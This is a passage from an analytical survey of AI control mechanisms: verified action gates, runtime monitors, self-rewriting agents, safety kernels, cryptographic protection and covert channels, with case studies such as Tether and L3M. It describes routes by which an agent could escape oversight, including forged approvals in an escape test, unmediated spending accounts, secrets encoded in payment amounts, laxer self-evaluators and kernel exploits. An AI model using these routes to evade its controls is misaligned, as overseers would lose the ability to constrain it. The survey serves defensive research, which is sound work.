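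An action gate can work without an answer to this question. Suppose a purchasing tool contains the same search and requests $1,000 if it finds a counterexample. Nobody knows whether the request will ever come, but if it comes when $70 is already recorded, the gate adds 70 and 1,000, compares the result with the limit of 100 and rejects the request. The calculation takes two integers and always finishes. The gate doesn't need to predict what the program behind the request will do or have access to its code.

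The gate's designers can promise that any attempt by the agent to overspend will fail, but not that the agent will never try. Pérez-Acle puts runtime monitors outside the impossibility result because a monitor changes what happens during execution, whereas the theorem concerns verdicts on the unaltered program.

Limiting how long programs run makes checking them possible, but still difficult. If each program may take at most *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run it for *T* steps and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong.

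Rice's theorem becomes relevant again when a single action contains a whole program. "Run this script" is one request, but its consequences depend on everything the script does. The hardest case is a request to install a new version of the AI, which an update gate has to handle.

A gate can judge a script by what it does when run in isolation, without having to predict anything from its text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate, developed largely at Google, for coding agents that may issue any shell command. The gate runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, records its system calls, and intercepts its network requests. It then translates the record into a vocabulary of eleven abstract actions, such as copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits all of the command's actions, the gate makes the changes permanent and sends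 the network requests. Otherwise it discards everything.

Tether's policies are written in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof checker, so policy writers can prove general facts about them, such as that no network access can occur after a sensitive file is read. Tether's trusted base is much larger than PocketFlow's. It includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy and the translation from system calls into abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues validated the translation with automatically generated tests rather than a proof.

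In tests on two benchmarks for coding agents, using one policy for all tasks, the gate blocked every attack within its scope. It also wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excluded attacks that broke no rule about data or privileges, and attacks through databases or background programs that the gate can't trace in detail. Unlike the proofs about the policies, which cover every possible command, the perfect blocking rate applies only to the attacks in those benchmarks.

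### What a monitor can enforce by halting

A correct gate can enforce only certain kinds of rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors that watch a system step by step, and halt it when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only *safety properties*. Such monitors include firewalls and the reference monitor of 1972.

"Safety" is a technical term here. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can undo it. More exactly, let *P* be the set of runs that the rule allows. *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning whose continuations are all outside *P*.

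The result follows from a monitor's limits. It observes only one run, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks on its own. It can't observe future steps, and the system may stop at any moment, so it must block a bad beginning even if later steps could repair it. It must intervene after finitely many steps, so every violation must be detectable in finite time.

Staying within the budget is a safety property, because overspending happens at a particular payment. Schneider's example, a rule that a program may send no messages after reading a file, is also a safety property. A monitor for that rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read".

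Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who must provide a service once a customer pays. After the seller takes the payment, a monitor can prevent it from doing anything except deliver the service, but can't make it deliver. The seller may do nothing, and however long the customer waits, the service could still come later.

A deadline turns this into a safety property, since any violation now happens at a definite time, but the monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If a purchasing agent must pay an invoice within 30 days, halting the agent on day 29 with the invoice still unpaid guarantees a violation, because the monitor cannot stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues later extended the theory to distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and gave exact conditions for enforceability in that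 setting.

Schneider's analysis also implies that several monitors running together enforce all of their rules at once. A company can therefore write one gate for its budget and another for its list of approved suppliers, and prove each correct separately.

### Holding actions back

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can suppress individual actions or insert new ones, as well as halt the system. They called a monitor with all three powers an edit automaton, and required it to be sound and transparent. A transparent monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule.

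How much the extra powers add depends on how strictly one reads "keeps its meaning". If the monitor must let each action of a legal run through before it considers the next, and programs may attempt any sequence of actions, then edit automata can enforce only safety properties, just like monitors that can only halt the program. This is because the monitor has to change a run that begins badly, and if that run would later have become legal, the monitor has altered a legal run.

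If only the overall result has to be equivalent, edit automata can enforce any rule on runs that end, provided the monitor can compute whether a finished sequence obeys the rule. The monitor holds back actions until the sequence so far is legal, then releases them. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, customers at a market take apples and pay for them, in either order. The monitor lets neither step take effect until it has detected both, so nobody can end up with apples they haven't paid for.

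*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the theory to programs that run forever and shows that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments do. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property. So are some rules that a monitor can't enforce if it can only halt the program, such as the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit.

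The monitor enforces the audit rule by holding back everything the program does until an audit takes place. It cannot make the program perform the audit, so it guarantees only that nothing takes effect without one. Some rules about eventual outcomes can't be enforced even this way. For example, a program may be required to eventually close every resource it opens. If it always opens a new one before closing the previous one, there may never be a moment when everything is closed and the monitor can release what it has held back.

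Holding actions back also works only if the program can continue without their results. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. AI agents depend heavily on such actions because they choose each step after seeing what the last one returned.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, therefore reworked the theory for agents whose actions are irreversible. A deterministic gate that must decide before each action can enforce exactly the safety properties whose legal beginnings it can recognise, apart from the degenerate rule that allows no run. This is strictly less than an edit automaton can enforce. For example, an edit automaton can enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate can't, because it has to decide about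 the payment at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may obstruct an agent that was about to confirm. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't enlarge the set of rules it can enforce, although it may make the gate less disruptive.

Tether falls between the two. It can hold back a command's file changes until it has judged the whole command, because those changes exist only in a disposable layer. But it can't take back a network request it has already forwarded.

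An irreversible gate can easily enforce spending limits. One of Ray's examples is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, for which the gate keeps one running total per recipient per day. Ray also shows that rules can be easy to apply but hard to analyse. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a policy is trivial if the policy uses two counters that can go down as well as up, though an algorithm can do so for caps on totals that only rise.

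### Truthfulness and information flow

Moon and Varshney restrict their method to rules about actions, their arguments, the resulting events and the state of the layer, so it doesn't cover truthfulness. A gate can check that the purchasing agent emails only approved suppliers and that every payment request has an explanation attached. Whether the emails and explanations are true depends on facts the gate doesn't have.

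A designer can have the gate use a learned judge to answer such a question. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. The gate can look up the recipient, but it has to rely on a fallible judge to detect personal information in the text. One can still prove that the gate blocks every email the judge flags if the recipient is not on the list. This proof remains valid even when the judge misses personal information and the gate lets the email through.

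Rules about information flow fail for a different reason. Suppose the purchasing agent knows the highest price the company is willing to pay, and the supplier must learn nothing about it. The agent offers $60. Whether this offer reveals anything depends on what the agent would have offered if the maximum had been different. No monitor can determine that from the record of the actual run, because it depends on runs that never took place. In Schneider's terms, the absence of information flow is not a property of individual runs, so it can't be a safety property.

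A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, and Tether does this with labels. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then issues the same upload command again. The gate allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. When a script reads one file and then writes to another, Sistla and colleagues have the gate treat the second file as containing data from the first, whether or not it does. The gate therefore misses no flow between the files it tracks, but it raises some false alarms.

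The restriction is more severe for the negotiating agent, which has to read the maximum to know when to stop bidding and then send offers to the supplier. A rule strict enough to guarantee that the supplier learns nothing about the maximum would block every offer.

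## Keeping the gate out of the system's reach

A proof about a gate applies only to the program its designers checked. If a later version of the AI edits the gate's code, rules or record of past spending, the proof no longer covers it. Premise 2 therefore requires a boundary the system cannot write across. Designers have built such boundaries from separate processes, separate machines, digital signatures and restricted programming languages. Each depends on something else staying out of the system's reach, such as a secret key or a compiler.

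### Rules stored inside the program

Suppose the purchasing agent has no external gate and keeps the $100 limit in its own source code. Its designers add an evaluator, also in the source, that rejects any new version without the limit. The agent proposes a version that keeps the limit but has a laxer evaluator, and the old evaluator accepts it because the limit is still there. The laxer evaluator then accepts a version without the limit, so the limit is lost even though each new version passed the check in force at the time.

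Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, model a program that rewrites itself in rounds. In each round, it reads its own source, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result with a stored evaluator, and writes its successor with a stored modification procedure. They prove that a finite sequence of these rounds can end in any source code, and that some sequences rewrite the evaluator and the core code that does the rewriting.

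The core needs special handling, because a program that overwrites the instruction it is executing may crash. The program first stores the new core as inactive data, then makes its successor start from the new core, and only afterwards overwrites the old one.

Their corollary is the point made earlier, that only a boundary outside the program can protect a safety rule unconditionally.

The corollary establishes that a fully self-rewriting design doesn't make any rule permanent, but not whether a given program will drop its rule, or how soon. To reach every possible program, the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modification procedure that works through all texts in order of length. A real program has its own evaluator and procedure, which together determine its successor. If that procedure always copies both the spending limit and itself unchanged, the limit will last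 forever. Zhang and colleagues accept that a stricter evaluator restricts the paths a program takes.

The result also assumes that the program can write to all of its own source, and existing agents usually can't. Gödel Agent, for example, rewrites the code that directs its language model but not the model itself. An operating system that denies an agent write access to a file already provides an external boundary for that file, as long as the agent can't change the permissions.

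### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel designed their kernel to be a boundary of this kind. It is a separate program, written in Rust, that authorises an AI system's actions, including changes to the system itself. They require four properties of any such control:

- **Process separation.** The control runs in its own process, and the AI cannot write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored data.
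- **Enforcement on the only path.** Every consequential action passes through the control before it takes effect, which is complete mediation.
- **Refusal on failure.** If the control is unreachable or returns an invalid answer, the action does not happen. If the control is missing at startup, the AI does not start.
- **External signed evidence.** Every approval leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can check, signed with a key that the control does not hold.

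These properties come from older work on access control and from the public logs that record website certificates. Dobrin and Chmiel's contribution is to require all four together for AI agents.

The third property gives the design its slogan, "no kernel, no agent". The agent's startup settings make it depend on the kernel, and it must stop taking consequential actions if it loses contact with the kernel for longer than a set period, so an agent that disables the kernel also disables itself. An attacker can cause an outage by overloading the kernel, but the outage should not lead to approval of actions the kernel would have refused.

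For the fourth property, the operator generates a key pair outside the kernel and keeps the private key, perhaps on a hardware token. The kernel gets only the public key. If an attacker takes over the kernel and makes it approve everything, the kernel still cannot sign the log as the operator. This exposes the takeover, but possibly after the kernel has approved something irreversible. The log also does not protect against an operator who signs a malicious policy. Dobrin and Chmiel plan to require approval from several people, but so far have only a prototype.

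Some of the kernel's policy has to change during normal use, such as the list of software modules that a worker program may import. A separate Python process holds this part, and the kernel passes changes to that process only if they come from approved roles and pass checks on their form and size. An empty list means "allow everything" for the path it covers, so clearing a list can remove a restriction without altering the kernel's code. Premise 2 must therefore cover the Python process and its data as well as the Rust program.

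### The escape test

The kernel normally governs ARYA's self-improving world model, but Dobrin and Chmiel tested it on a replica to avoid exposing confidential data to a hostile agent. The system's ordinary improvement loop would have been an easy test because it stops after proposing about ten changes, so they built an agent whose objective was to escape. It could forge or replay operator approvals, create its own signing keys, disguise which components belonged to the protected core, and call the kernel from any part of the program.

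The core included the policy, the autonomy settings, the code through which the system submits changes to itself, and the compiled kernel. In 1,000 attempted self-modifications, the kernel refused all 704 that targeted the core and authorised the 296 that did not. After the researchers used the kill switch, which sets the permitted autonomy to zero, the kernel refused another 300 modifications, 91 of them harmless.

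In three simpler settings, they also sent 6,240 hostile authorisation requests: 100 to the decision function alone, 102 to a copy on a clean virtual machine, and 6,038 to the compiled kernel over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. None bypassed the gate. The requests to the kernel included 3,015 forged approvals, which all failed, whereas a genuine operator approval worked.

These totals make the evidence look broader than it is. A deterministic gate gives identical requests the same answer, so thousands of similar forgeries largely repeat one experiment. The variety of attacks therefore matters more than their number. Dobrin and Chmiel used eight classes of attack in the decision-function tests and say the results do not cover others. They also did not confirm that authorised changes persisted, so some of the 296 approved modifications may not have worked.

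The most important limit is the assumption that the adversary could not read the operator's private key or write to the environment of the Python policy process. Either ability might have let it obtain approval without forging anything. The test therefore supports the claim that the kernel rejects false credentials, but it assumes part of premise 2.

Outsiders can rerun the kernel's proofs and robustness tests from its published code, but they have only the company's records of the escape test. Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live deployment.

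### What the kernel's proofs cover

Dobrin and Chmiel proved properties of two things. One is a small function in a *circuit breaker*, which stops software from calling a service that keeps failing. The breaker lets calls through when closed, blocks them when open, and allows one trial call when half-open. The function's inputs are the breaker's state, whether a waiting period has ended, and whether a trial call is already under way. Using the verifier Kani, they proved that the function permits a call only when the breaker is closed, half-open with no trial under way, or open with the waiting period over.

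The function has only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible inputs, and the researchers also wrote an ordinary test that tries them all. For a function this small, exhaustive testing and proof give the same coverage.

The other proof uses the solver Z3 and applies to a symbolic model of the gate. It shows that when the modeled gate is set to refuse on failure, it passes a request only if there was an "allow" verdict and no communication error. It does not show that the verdict was right.

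| Claim about the kernel | Support |
|---|---|
| The circuit breaker permits calls only in the stated cases | Proof covering all 12 inputs |
| The modelled gate does not treat a communication error as approval | Proof about the model |
| The policy code, signatures and log work correctly | Tests |
| The agent cannot read the operator's key or alter the policy process's environment | Assumption |

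The verified function is also part of the client library, which runs inside whatever program calls the kernel. If the agent can rewrite that program, it can also rewrite the breaker, by Dobrin and Chmiel's own argument about shared memory. Safety then depends on the separate kernel and the other checkpoints, which have no comparable proof.

The kernel's history shows why it matters which parts have been tested but not formally verified. Dobrin and Chmiel first wrote it in Python and then translated it into Rust. The two versions gave byte-identical output on 1,000 generated requests, apart from four fields that they expected to differ. After the Rust version was deployed, the first full daily comparison found nine discrepancies that the sampled tests had missed, including some in the kernel's decisions.

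### An immutable core with improvable checks

In *ARYA*, Dobrin and Chmiel allow the system to improve its own "safety validation". This is compatible with an immutable core if the system can change only the additional checks and the kernel rejects every change to the core. The escape test supports this reading, since the kernel rejected such changes.

However, *ARYA* assigns "immutable module protection" to static analysis, the first of the five validation stages. If the system may rewrite that stage, the check that keeps the core fixed is open to change, like the evaluator in the purchasing agent's source. The kernel would still have to refuse the later edit to the core. The core in the escape test also did not explicitly include the formal verifier, the isolated trial environment or the regression tests. A new version of the system that weakened these could leave the kernel intact and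 make it easier for other harmful changes to pass.

Requiring a proof that each such change preserves the safety invariants helps if the invariants specify what the checks must catch. If they require only that the checks run, a much weaker set of checks could satisfy them. Pu and colleagues likewise conclude that when an improvement mechanism changes, the evaluations and safeguards for later updates need to be reassessed.

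*ARYA* also lets the limits on self-improvement widen as the system builds up a good record and narrow again after incidents. This need not violate premise 2, because the designers can treat the record as part of the gate's state, like the running total *s*, and the formula that converts the record into limits as part of a fixed rule. They must then show that the widest limits are safe, because a system could behave well for as long as it takes to reach them.

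### Governable AI

Wang and colleagues put the gate on a different device from the AI. In their main example, a self-driving car, the AI sends commands to a controller, and only the controller connects to the steering, brakes and sensors. A rule enforcement module on the controller acts as the gate. Wang and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **H1.** The AI and the critical system run on physically separate devices.
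- **H2.** Attacks come through software and networks, not through physical tampering.
- **H3.** People can write rules that would keep society safe from foreseeable risks if something fully enforced them.

H3 is a form of premise 4. H2 rules out, for example, an AI that uses a robot to rewire the controls. Wang and colleagues describe an adversary that can deceive, but none of the nine attack paths they analyse involves deceiving a person who holds a signing key.

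Digital signatures protect the rules. A signature scheme uses a private key to sign data and a matching public key to check the signature. To approve new rules, an official plugs a USB key into an offline terminal. The terminal computes a *hash* of the rules, a short value that changes if the text changes. A chip in the USB key signs the hash without revealing the private key. The controller later recomputes the hash and checks the signature with a public key built into the enforcement module. If the AI has altered the rules in transit, the check fails and the module keeps the old ones. The designers can also require signatures from several officials.

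A security chip on the controller, called a trusted platform module, protects the software. At startup, each layer of software, from the boot program to the operating system to the enforcement module, must have a valid signature before it can load.

These checks establish that the controller has loaded the software that people signed, but not that the software is free of exploitable bugs. If the signed operating system has a flaw in how it handles network messages, the chip will still load it, and an attacker can exploit the flaw while the system is running. Wang and colleagues assume an adversary that can find every vulnerability, yet treat attacks on the operating system as blocked because the chip verifies it. Their prototype uses Linux, which is much larger than the operating system that Anderson's panel considered too big to analyse completely.

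The experiments test the basic mechanisms. The prototype refused to load a modified enforcement module or rule file, and it stopped another program from opening the port that controls the actuators. In a separate trial, GPT-4o-mini planned routes on small maps. Its success rate fell from 90% on 3 × 3 maps to 10% on 7 × 7 maps, but was 100% on every size when the gate rejected illegal moves and prompted the model to try again. These results show that the parts work together, but GPT-4o-mini is a very weak stand-in for an adversary with "infinite intelligence", and it wasn't trying to break the gate in the route trial.

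### Cryptography against unlimited intelligence

Wang and colleagues claim that cryptographic protection does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is, if its mathematical assumptions hold and the keys stay secret. On this view, even an infinitely intelligent AI would have to try every possible key. They calculate that if eight billion people each ran a 128-core processor, searching for one 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

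This calculation is about computing power. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break any such signature scheme by guessing, since the public key allows it to check each guess. The claim therefore holds only if the attacker's computing power is limited, however intelligent the attacker is. Within that limit, the scheme is secure only if there is no shortcut that avoids most of the guessing, and a more intelligent attacker would be better at finding shortcuts.

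Cryptographers have good reasons to trust widely studied schemes, but they have not proved that no shortcuts exist. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Wang and colleagues' claim therefore depends mostly on its condition, "provided the assumptions hold". The claim is true almost by definition if this means that no practical shortcut exists, but a sufficiently capable AI could make it false if it means only that nobody has published one.

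The calculation also doesn't fit the signature schemes they suggest (RSA-3072, ECDSA and Ed25519). An attacker of RSA would try to factor a large number, which is far faster than trying every key. For a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, such as Ed25519 uses, the best known general attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps rather than 2²⁵⁶. That is still infeasible, but a large enough quantum computer could break all three schemes by a known method.

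Wang and colleagues' formal proof does not settle the matter, because it does not model an attacker's computing power. One of its axioms is that two different inputs never have the same hash, which is false for any fixed-length hash because there are more possible inputs than outputs. The usual assumption is that inputs with the same hash exist but are too hard to find. The proof also starts from a signature on the genuine enforcement module and shows that the controller will load only that module. This covers an attacker who swaps the module and keeps the old signature, but not one who forges a new signature, which is the case that would test the claim about intelligence.

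### Attacks found by AI in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gives evidence on how well schemes that experts trust hold up against a capable AI. Its main target was HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

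HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognising when two *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the same grid described differently. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain hidden symmetry of the lattice would help an attacker, but did not know whether anyone could find one for HAWK. The model found one, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover the key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum.

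The second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The model made the best attack on a weakened version of AES between 200 and 800 times faster. That version uses 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it is impractical even against the weakened version, and it does not work on full AES. The HAWK attack did not affect the other post-quantum candidates or lattice cryptography in general. Neither result weakened RSA-3072, ECDSA or Ed25519.

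Other tests suggest that HAWK was not an isolated case. The Hacker News (2026) reported on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that academic researchers built with Anthropic. Five models each broke six to twelve full-strength schemes in the benchmark's harder tier.

In follow-up experiments that Anthropic calls preliminary, Mythos Preview found practical attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers. One recovers a key for LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, when it is reduced from 24 rounds to 13, and runs in under an hour on a modern desktop computer. The other recovers a key for Serpent-128 when it is reduced from 32 rounds to 6. Neither attack applies to the full cipher, but Anthropic hopes to improve these results and develop attacks on other ciphers.

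These attacks show that a scheme can suddenly become easier to break and that its users may not be the first to know, though they don't show that a signed gate is easy to defeat. HAWK's designers learned of the attack from Anthropic, but a system trying to escape its gate would have no reason to disclose one. Checking an attack can also take longer than finding it. The model found the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct.

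An attacker may not need new mathematics. Anthropic also reports that the same model found exploitable errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to sign and encrypt data. Such errors can defeat a signature check even if the signature scheme is secure. An operator can prepare for flaws in the scheme or its code by making both replaceable, but replacing either one changes the gate, and someone has to authorise that change safely.

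### Separate permissions in L3M

Many self-improving agents need to write and run new code, so a boundary that forbade this would make them useless. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that lets agents extend their own tools without extending their authority. The system is written in Lean 4, and agents write their new tools in the same language.

At startup, L3M gives the agent *capability tokens*, one for each thing its grant permits, such as using a particular folder or a network allowance. Every function that touches files, the network or another program requires the matching token as an input. Lean's type checker rejects any network call in a tool that lacks the network token. A tool's type therefore shows which permissions it needs, so a person can see them without studying the code.

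L3M also splits powers that would be dangerous together. An agent may build a program, but needs a separate grant to run it. It may give permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself, and it cannot write to the record that holds its own grant. It may edit a build script, but only a human can approve the script. The approval applies to a hash of the exact text the person read, so any later edit cancels it. This safeguard again relies on cryptography, because an agent that could write two scripts with the same hash could get one approved and run the other.

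Eisenach and colleagues proved that a new agent's initial grant never exceeds its parent's, that no agent can issue a grant to itself, and that a tool written by an agent can use only approved building blocks. The last proof covers the building blocks that the tool names directly. It relies on the code that supplies them being correct, and on Lean correctly translating source text into the form its proof checker reads. The build process prevents agents from forging tokens, but they have not proved that it always will.

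L3M thus avoids a central assumption of Zhang and colleagues' corollary, because its agents can add to their own code but cannot write everywhere. A programming language enforces part of this boundary, so that language's tools are part of the trusted base. People can also widen an agent's permissions later, and the proved limit on the whole tree of agents does not cover those grants.

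## Effects that bypass the gate and errors the proof does not cover

An AI system that cannot alter its gate may still be able to act without using it. Premise 3, complete mediation, rules this out, but a proof about the gate alone cannot establish that premise, because it covers only the requests the gate receives. Even for those requests, the proof depends on a trusted base that includes the compiler, the hardware and the code that carries requests in and payments out.

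### A second account

Suppose the company with the $100 spending gate also has an account with an old supplier, which ships goods immediately and invoices at the end of the month. This account isn't connected to the gate. If one of the agent's rewritten tools orders $500 of goods there, the gate's record stays at $70, but the company has spent $570.

Let *u* be the spending that does not pass through the gate. The company wants to limit *s* + *u*, but the proof limits only *s*.

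Once the recorded total is close to $100, only tools that use the other account can complete large purchases, so the selection loop will favour them even if the agent isn't looking for a way round the gate.

The company could close the account, route its orders through the gate, or have the supplier cap it at $50, which would limit total spending to $150. Each remedy works only if someone knows the account exists. A more general defence is to give only the gate the passwords and keys that authorise payments, so that the agent can't use an account just by finding it. Even this fails if the supplier ships goods to anyone who writes from the company's email address and the agent can send email from it.

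### The confinement problem

Information leaks are harder to stop than unauthorised payments. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else wrote. The customer can use a wrong answer as evidence of a fault, but will usually have no sign that the program has passed the data to its owner. The confinement problem is to run such a program so that it can't leak the data, whatever its code does.

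Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds.

- **Storage channels** use anything that the service can write and another program can read. Besides files, this includes less obvious storage, such as whether a file is currently locked.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. A service that bills for its work could encode data in the amount.
- **Covert channels** are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how heavily the service loads the computer. Another program can detect the load from its own speed. (Current usage often counts storage channels as covert too.)

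A covert channel may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code will still get the message through reliably if the service has any effect on the other program. Slow channels can matter because some secrets are short. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key takes just over four minutes to send.

The spending gate has a legitimate channel of this kind. Suppose the agent knows a secret and may pay approved suppliers any whole number of dollars from 1 to 64. It can convey six bits of the secret per payment through its choice of amount, and the gate will correctly accept every payment until the budget runs out.

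Total isolation would solve the confinement problem, but a program that cannot even ask the operating system for a file is rarely useful. Lampson therefore proposed that every program the service calls must be either trusted or confined. He also proposed a rule he called masking, which requires the customer to determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, if the company fixed the price of each order in advance, the agent could no longer encode information in the price. To mask covert channels, the operating system might have to slow the service down or generate unnecessary disk activity. This can be inefficient, and a more efficient option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

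All of these measures require a list of the channels. Lampson thought the number was finite, but that in a system of even moderate complexity there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel". A claim of complete mediation should therefore specify the kind of effect it covers. Designers have a fair chance of listing every system that can move the company's money, but much less chance of listing every effect an outsider could observe.

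### Interface width

Even with complete mediation, where every effect passes through the gate, the value of a guarantee depends on how much each permitted action can do. Let Eff(*a*) be the set of outside effects that action *a* can produce. Under complete mediation, all the AI's outside effects lie in the union of Eff(*a*) over the permitted actions. A narrow interface makes this union small enough for a person to examine.

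Suppose the purchasing agent has four actions: pay an approved supplier, read a file in one folder, email an approved supplier, and add a line to a log. The company can consider the worst that each action could do. Now suppose the company adds a fifth, "run a shell command", which passes any text instruction to the operating system. Unless something else restricts the command, it can delete files, open network connections, start other programs and, if the machine stores any payment details, spend money. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". The proof about the gate remains correct, but the limits on the other four actions no longer limit the agent.

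The number of action types is a poor measure of an interface's width. The interface that Moon and Varshney verified for PocketFlow has only four types, but they include calls to tools on an approved list. The interface is narrow if the list contains only a calculator and a calendar. Adding a tool that runs arbitrary Python code requires no change to the proof, but it lets the agent do almost anything that the surrounding sandbox allows.

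Moon and Varshney conclude that designers should focus on choosing narrow interfaces. This advice suits a purchasing agent better than a coding agent, which needs to run programs that nobody has seen before. Designers of more flexible agents have tried to enforce mediation either in the language the agent's programs are written in or in the operating system that runs them.

### A language without direct effects

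McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, takes the first approach. McCann works at Mashin, the company that develops the system. A Mashin program can only compute and issue *directives*, which are requests to an interpreter. There are 14 types, including calling a language model, storing a memory and making a web request. For each directive, the interpreter runs four checks, carries out the effect, and then runs three more steps, one of which records what happened. If a check fails, the program goes into an endless loop and the effect never occurs. A program that supervises other programs can also act only through directives, so the same checks apply to it.

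McCann's main safety theorem, which has a machine-checked proof, is that no program run through the interpreter ever produces an illegal outside effect, even if the program runs forever. Legality depends on a flag that starts as "not allowed". A check sets the flag to "allowed", and an effect is legal only while the flag has that value. McCann also proves that an effect with no check before it is illegal, so the definition of legality doesn't accept everything.

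The main theorem is weaker than the slogan "every effect is governed" suggests, because in McCann's definition a check sets the flag to "allowed" whatever the check's result, and nothing ever sets it back. A program that failed one check and then made a thousand payments would satisfy the definition. The real interpreter should not permit this, because it is designed to repeat the checks for each directive, and McCann proves separately that a denied directive produces no effect. The main theorem alone is not enough evidence of that protection.

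The theorem also holds for any *handler* (the code that carries out an approved directive), even one that made a payment whenever a program asked to fetch a web page. Whether the effect matches the request depends on the trusted base and on two assumptions McCann states explicitly, that the running software implements the model faithfully and that there are no hidden effects. The second assumption is premise 3. The language makes it easier to satisfy, because programs have no ordinary means of acting directly, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

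McCann tested the first assumption by rewriting the formal specification as a 148-line program and comparing its decisions with those of the running system on random inputs. On the 188th input, the specification allowed a program to execute a system command, but the running system refused because one part of it checked for a permission that another part had never defined. Each part worked correctly alone, so ordinary tests had missed the fault. The system erred in the safe direction by refusing a command it should have allowed. After the repair, more than 70,000 random inputs produced no disagreement.

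This is good evidence about the permission logic, but not about every route to an outside effect. McCann is more cautious in the list of limitations than in the account of the tests. There, McCann describes the tests as comparing the formal model with the small test program, not directly with the running system.

The faulty case also involved an action that can have many effects. Executing a system command is a single directive, and the interpreter checks whether the program may issue it. Once approved, the command can do whatever the operating system permits. Checking every directive controls the program's access to the outside world, but it does not limit what an approved directive can do there.

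### Monitoring in the operating system

Tether, the gate for coding agents described earlier, mediates a script's effects at the level of the operating system. Any program normally has to send the kernel a request to open a file or a network connection, so Tether can trace these requests without analyzing the script's code.

Sistla and colleagues used a policy of 24 rules in their experiments and proved in Lean that it maintains seven invariants. For example, if the agent starts without secret data, data labeled "secret" never enters its context. Once the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, it can't gain administrator privileges. The proofs cover every starting state and sequences of actions of any length, but they apply to real commands only if the tracing software translates every relevant system call into the right abstract action.

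Earlier versions of Tether did not always do so. In a test with ten tasks, the researchers instructed a Gemini model to steal a protected file or tamper with a protected folder. At first, 40% of the attacks succeeded. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. Fixes to the tracing software reduced the success rate to zero by the third version. A proof that the policy never allows a secret file to leave could not have revealed these gaps, because the policy had not received an accurate account of what the commands had done.

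Tether cannot trace everything a program does, and it handles several of these gaps by forbidding the operations involved. Linux programs can move data through shared memory without the usual read and write calls, so Tether blocks access to such mechanisms. Tether stops tracing when a command's main process ends, so a background process could continue unobserved, but a policy can forbid background processes altogether. Encrypted web traffic is a larger problem for real use because Tether can currently read its contents only for the simulated websites in the experiments, though other software for decrypting it exists.

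In the main evaluation, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but it also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked, which a cautious user might want to know about anyway. In another 17, a command such as a text search had opened a sensitive file in passing, and Tether had to treat the file as read by the agent.

The scope matters as much as the perfect score. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a person or a model to judge the content of what the agent wrote. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect and block these operations, but can't yet follow the data through them. Blocking database operations preserves mediation, but it also prevents an agent that needs a database from doing its job.

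Tether also depends on the kernel being secure. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain higher privileges and went unnoticed for nearly ten years. An agent that exploited such a flaw might be able to switch off the tracing.

### The record of verified software

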